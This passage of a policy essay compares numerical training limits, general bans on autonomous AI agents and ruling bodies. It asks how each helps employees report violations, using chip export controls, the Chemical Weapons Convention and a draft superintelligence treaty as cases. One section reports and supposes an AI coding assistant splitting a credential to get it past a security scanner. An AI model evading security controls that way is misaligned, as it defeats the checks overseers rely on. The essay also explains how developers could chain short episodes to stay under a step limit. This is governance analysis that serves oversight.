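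Employees can forge records too, and an official who has only a screenshot cannot tell who forged it. The safest course is for the engineer to say where the original record is and let an inspector collect it.

Most staff know only part of a project. The paper on Meta's Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and few of them could have described the whole effort. An employee who sees a single setting can make an honest mistake about what it means. The 400 steps might belong to a test that never updated the model, or to a different run that the company had registered with a higher limit. The employee's report should therefore give the run number, the date and the record she looked at, so that an inspector can rule out such explanations.

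Declared limits make partial knowledge less of an obstacle. An engineer who knows only how often the history was condensed can still contradict a claim about short episodes, and a colleague in the data centre can contradict a claim about chip-hours. Under a general prohibition, neither could say much about whether the finished model was an agent. A company can still divide the work so finely that no ordinary employee knows the actual value of any declared figure.

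### Protecting trade secrets

To convince an official that a project is building an agent, an engineer might have to hand over planning documents, training code and examples of what the model can do. Competitors would pay for much of that material, and her employer could accuse her of stealing it. Her report on run 17 contains a run number, two step limits and the round in which the limit changed, but nothing about the model's parameters or how the learning algorithm works.

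Baker and colleagues recommend that the company and the verifiers agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. A report could describe a possible violation in general terms and direct investigators to further information, but an employee could not transfer models, data or code outside a secure system. The parties could also agree on which questions verifiers may ask, so that staff could tell the company if someone was using the interviews to collect its secrets.

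An agreement of this kind is easier to write when the rule consists of declared figures, because the parties can list them. The agreement would also tell employees in advance which facts they may disclose, which matters after the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI fired. The figures could still be sensitive, since a rival might learn something from the length of a company's episodes or the number of its training tasks. The authority would therefore have to keep the declarations and reports confidential, and outsiders would have to trust its account of whether they matched.

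## What fixed limits miss, and who can rule on doubtful cases

The engineer on run 17 could write a convincing report because her company had exceeded its own limit. A more careful company might have built the same assistant without exceeding any limit, and she would not have had that evidence. Developers can design their work to stay under a published limit, progress in AI can make the limit too generous, and staff may assume that anything below it is allowed.

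### Chips that fit the limit

Nvidia's response to American export controls shows how quickly a company can adapt its products to a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, below the second limit. The H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100, followed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later reported training its V3 model, one of the strongest open models of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

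In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange and set new ones for processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. These covered the A800 and the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20. It scored 2,368 on the department's measure of total processing performance, and one of the new limits began at 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 too, but it relaxed that decision within months.

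The limits still had an effect, since the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. Nvidia was entitled to design chips that complied, so an Nvidia engineer who thought the A800 defeated the purpose of the controls had no violation to report.

An AI developer could avoid a limit more cheaply than a chip company can. Suppose a law allows at most 100 steps per training episode. The developer could stop each episode at step 100, save the files and the model's notes, and start another episode with an instruction to continue. Ten episodes would make up a 1,000-step task, but the log would show no episode longer than 100 steps unless the law counted the whole task as one episode. Even then, the developer could train the model on thousands of 90-step tasks and let customers run it for as long as they liked, and the limit would not measure how well the model handled longer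 tasks.

### Limits that go out of date

The draft superintelligence treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would, after $n$ years, take:

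$$F_n = \frac{10^{24}}{3^n}$$

After four years that is about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which the treaty starts to monitor training. By then, a developer still training at the original limit would be producing models that would take 81 times as much computing today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

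The treaty addresses this problem by restricting research into better training methods and by letting officials change the limits. The head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block it. An engineer would therefore need to know which limit applied on the day of a run, since a run that broke an emergency limit might have been legal after that limit lapsed.

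A limit on steps would also go out of date, though nobody has a comparable estimate of how fast. As models improve, they may do in 50 steps what once took 200, partly by writing longer scripts. A limit of 100 steps would then allow more independent work each year, even if the rule and the logged step counts stayed the same.

### Dangerous work within the limit

Suppose the company keeps to 100 steps and trains its assistant only to fix bugs. During testing, the assistant splits up an access credential to get it past a security scanner, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Every declared figure still matches the log. An engineer who has learned that a violation means a mismatch between the two may treat this as a bug and not think to tell the regulator.

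A numerical limit also lets her manager reply "We are within the limits", which is true and easy to check. Under a general prohibition, he would have to explain why an assistant that evades security controls is still a tool. With no broken limit to cite, the engineer might not report the assistant's behavior, much as the English hospital staff were unlikely to report a colleague who improvised. Laws that protect warnings about danger might not help her either, because disguising one credential in a test is far from catastrophic.

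### Settling the meaning before or after

Lawyers and economists have long compared precise rules with general standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A ban on driving above 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving faster than is reasonable is a standard. Similarly, a limit of 100 steps is a rule, and "do not train autonomous agents" is a standard.

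Rules usually take more effort to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the judge assessing what she did. Kaplow argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than a standard that gets its content later. He was writing about people deciding whether to do something, but an employee deciding whether to report it has to do the same interpreting.

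A small calculation shows when the extra work of writing a limit pays off. Let $F$ be the additional hours needed to write it, $n$ the number of projects that someone has to judge, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ the hours needed to judge one project under the standard and under the rule. The limit saves time overall if:

$$n\,(c_s - c_r) > F$$

Suppose it takes 3,800 extra hours to set a good limit, 40 hours to decide individually whether a project is an agent, and 2 hours to compare a project's log with the limit. The limit then saves time once there are more than 100 projects. If progress in AI forces the regulator to redo the work of setting the limit every year, the limit saves time only if there are more than 100 projects a year. Large developers together might register that many training runs. For a new kind of project that turns up once or twice, it makes more sense to wait and judge it individually.

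Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how precise a rule is and when its content is decided are separate matters. A crude limit, such as 100 steps for all training, could stop a harmless maths tutor that needs 120 steps and allow an office agent that needs 40. Lawmakers could reduce both errors by adding detail, such as a lower limit for training that uses email or customer records, and still settle everything in advance. But every added distinction takes work to write, gives staff something else to learn and gives developers another limit to design around.

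### Listed chemicals and a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses both methods. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and keeps it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is an ordinary industrial chemical, but it is a chemical weapon when a government drops it on a town.

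The convention also sets numerical limits and declaration duties for chemicals on three lists, called schedules. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, which have few or no peaceful uses. Factories that make more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, which industry uses in large quantities, must declare it. The schedules determine what companies declare and what inspectors check. The convention states explicitly that they do not define what a chemical weapon is, so an unlisted chemical can still be one.

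The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had worked at the Moscow institute that developed a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok. In September 1992, the month negotiators finished the text of the convention, he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fedorov, published an article revealing that Russia had continued to develop such weapons. The new agents were not on the convention's lists. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov and prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994.

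The convention was not yet in force, so he was not reporting a breach of it, but his case shows how far each part could help somebody in his position. The lists would have given him nothing to cite, since a chemist could have checked every chemical in the laboratory against them and found no match. The definition by purpose would have covered the programme, which was meant to produce weapons. But he would have had to persuade outsiders of that purpose, and a government could have replied that it was studying the agents for defence. Officials in Washington disagreed over the same kind of argument in 2001, when they considered the copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

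The lists took much longer to change. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack broke the convention even though no schedule listed the agent. In November 2019 member states agreed to add some Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. After that, a chemist who came across one of the added agents could point to an entry on the list.

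About 27 years passed between the article and the decision. One reason to be cautious about listing a new weapon is that anyone can learn from a public list which chemicals are worth trying. If AI regulators published an exact list of forbidden training methods, they would likewise be telling a secret project which methods work.

Neither part of the convention protects informants. A list makes it easier for an employee to demonstrate a breach, while a ban by purpose covers breaches that nobody foresaw. A breach of a ban by purpose is much harder to prove, so it would help an employee who reports one if someone could tell her whether she was right.

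### Asking the Research Controls division

The draft superintelligence treaty creates a body to rule on doubtful cases. Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. Its examples include better methods of training general-purpose systems and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits on computing. It allows research on particular applications that does not advance general abilities.

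A better method for training a coding assistant on long tasks might or might not count as restricted research. It serves one application, but it may also teach researchers how to train general agents. The treaty assigns such questions to the technical body's Research Controls division, which has a representative from each member country. The division sorts restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. It also answers questions from governments, organizations and individual researchers about what is restricted and what is prohibited, so an engineer could ask without her employer's permission.

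The drafters compare the division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes similar decisions about American nuclear secrets. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a private researcher can create a secret by accident and needs an official who can tell her whether she has. Article IX of the treaty would add a secure channel for researchers who accidentally make a restricted discovery, which an engineer could use without accusing anybody.

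Above the monitoring threshold, the treaty also limits developers to training methods on an approved list, so a new method is forbidden until the technical body adds it. An employee at a large project could report that an unfamiliar method was missing from the list without having to decide whether it was dangerous, much as the engineer on run 17 could report a missing amendment.

Article VIII sets no deadline for the division's answers. Run 17 lasted six days, so even a quick answer might come after the training had finished. The treaty allows auditors from the United States and China to work inside selected high-risk organizations, including those whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. An on-site auditor could answer faster, but colleagues might notice who went to see him.

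The engineer's question might also reach more people than she expects. Article X requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the compliance information it receives, unfiltered. It also protects the identity of whistleblowers, but does not specify how the two duties fit together or whether someone who only asks about a boundary counts as a whistleblower. If she describes her project in enough detail to get a useful answer, a rival government may learn about it, and her employer might then accuse her of leaking.

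The division would not be fully independent either. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could block a ruling against a project it wanted to protect.

### Advice on whether to report

An adviser at the body that Beri and Baker propose would only need to decide whether an employee's evidence gave her reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, not whether it had done so. He could do that without contacting the company, which would make the process faster and safer for her.

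If he said yes, she could report with more confidence, and she might later show a court that an expert had found her belief reasonable. Beri and Baker sketch the idea in a few sentences and leave open whether a court would have to accept the adviser's view. If he mistakenly said no, she would probably stay silent, and if she reported anyway, her employer could argue that an official had told her she had no case. The law could prevent that argument by keeping the advice confidential unless she chose to reveal it.

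An adviser could help with more than the law. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowers were often under severe stress, which they think affected people's judgment. Between 57 and 67 per cent of their sample suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. They studied well-known cases, so the rates for all whistleblowers may differ.

The service would need enough people to answer promptly. Critics of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme say that 30 to 50 employees sift tens of thousands of tips a year, or several hundred each. An employee with an unclear question could wait a long time in the same queue.

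### Asking experts without naming the company

AIWI's Third Opinion service, which passes employees' questions to independent experts, needs no new law. Its website gives the invented example of Tom, who works at Omega AI Labs and is unsure whether it is a problem that the company does not publish the results of its model tests. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" On an anonymous call, staff help him turn this into questions about what a lab should consider before deciding whether to publish, and about which leading companies have published their tests. Three researchers could advise him, two of whom he suggested. The answers take about three weeks, and Tom uses them to argue inside the company for a change of policy.

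The engineer on the coding assistant could ask which public projects have used episodes of several hours, but she could not mention run 17. AIWI advises people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out who sent it. If only four people know about the change from 100 to 400 steps, a question that includes those numbers would fail this test. A vaguer question is safer but will get a less specific answer.

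If the engineer is still worried after the experts reply, AIWI puts her in touch with organizations whose conversations with her are legally privileged, so she can discuss confidential details with their lawyers. Where the law allows, AIWI can also introduce the experts to the lawyers, who can then combine the experts' technical knowledge with the engineer's facts without her sending company documents to a stranger.

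AIWI does not promise that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the process will keep her completely anonymous. It stores no email addresses, so she has to keep logging in to check for an answer. It tells experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. The service also aims to reduce false alarms, and some users presumably learn that their worries were unfounded. That helps the official who would otherwise receive the report, but a reassuring answer to an oversimplified question could stop a justified report.

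### How a ruling can shelter bad conduct

Companies can ask questions too, and may describe their projects in the most favourable way. Suppose a company tells the Research Controls division that it wants to train an assistant that "runs tests and revises its code", and the division agrees that this is a tool. A year later, the assistant works for hours across several context windows, but the manager still cites the ruling because the assistant does still run tests and revise its code. An engineer who doubted him before may now give up, because an official body appears to have answered her question.

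American tax law has a partial solution. A taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service how it would treat a planned transaction. The answer, called a private letter ruling, protects only the taxpayer who asked, and only if they described the facts fully and accurately. The agency publishes the rulings with identifying details removed, so others can see its reasoning.

A ruling on AI training could work the same way if it stated the facts as numbers. If the division approved "up to 100 steps per episode, on 400 software repairs, with no network access", the engineer could compare run 17 with the ruling as easily as with a declaration. The ruling would stop protecting the company once the steps rose to 400. It could also expire after perhaps a year, so that the company had to submit an updated description of the project. Staff would need a copy of the ruling, because a manager's summary might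 omit the conditions.

Some rulings will be wrong even when the company has told the truth. The division might accept that a software repair model will stay specialised, and engineers might later discover that it also handles office work. An employee who reports this should keep her protection if she has facts the division did not consider. Otherwise the ruling would count against her claim that her belief was reasonable, and companies would have a reason to obtain rulings early, before anyone knew much about the model.

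### Three designs for the coding assistant

The invented company's coding assistant went through six stages, from autocomplete to general office work. Three versions of a tools-only rule would treat those stages differently:

- Numbers alone: no reinforcement learning episode may exceed 100 steps or one hour, and a whole task counts as one episode.
- A general prohibition alone: nobody may train a general autonomous agent.
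- Both, with a ruling body: the same limits and the same prohibition apply, and an independent body answers questions from companies and staff within ten working days.

The table gives what an engineer who knew the facts could report at each stage.

| Stage | Numbers alone | General prohibition alone | Both, with a ruling body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autocomplete, by imitation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
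| 2. Whole programs in one response | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Running tests and retrying | Nothing; 11 steps is within the limit | Probably nothing, though some staff may worry | Nothing |
| 4. Fixing issues in a repository | Any episode over 100 steps or an hour | A disputed claim that a bug-fixer is an agent | Any episode over a limit; a question about the rest |
| 5. Tasks across several context windows | A clear breach | A stronger claim, which the manager can answer by saying the model only writes code | A clear breach |
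| 6. General office work | Nothing, if each task is short | A strong claim | A strong claim under the prohibition, which the body can confirm |

If a rule has only numerical limits, the engineer has her best evidence at stages 4 and 5 and may have none at stage 6, the stage a tools-only rule most needs to stop. A general prohibition, by contrast, covers an office agent with short tasks and agents that learn by imitation, but staff would still argue about whether it covers the earlier long coding tasks.

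The combined design covers more, but lawmakers would have to decide what legal effect staying under the limits has. If it makes a project legal, the prohibition adds nothing and the office agent is allowed. If it has no legal effect, companies with short training runs and their staff face the same uncertainty as before. Lawmakers could compromise by presuming that a project under the limits is legal unless someone produces specific evidence against it, such as task files from several unrelated kinds of work, or messages showing that the company split one long task into short ones to avoid the limit. An engineer could look for this evidence without first deciding what an agent is, although people could still disagree somewhat about which kinds of work are "unrelated".

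The authority would also need to separate the two kinds of report. In the earlier invented example, most reports under the declared limit were right, while most under the general prohibition were wrong. If officials could not tell the two kinds apart, they could expect only one in five reports to be right. Reports of a broken limit should go straight to an inspector, who can compare the log with the declaration. Reports that depend on the meaning of "agent" should go to the ruling body first. In the example, these reports would keep one or two people busy for a year.

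A ruling body could also help keep the limits up to date. If staff at several companies asked about training on short office tasks, and the body kept ruling that it needed approval, lawmakers could add a lower limit for such training. Lawmakers would still have to act faster than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did, and each change would have to reach the engineers who compare the logs.
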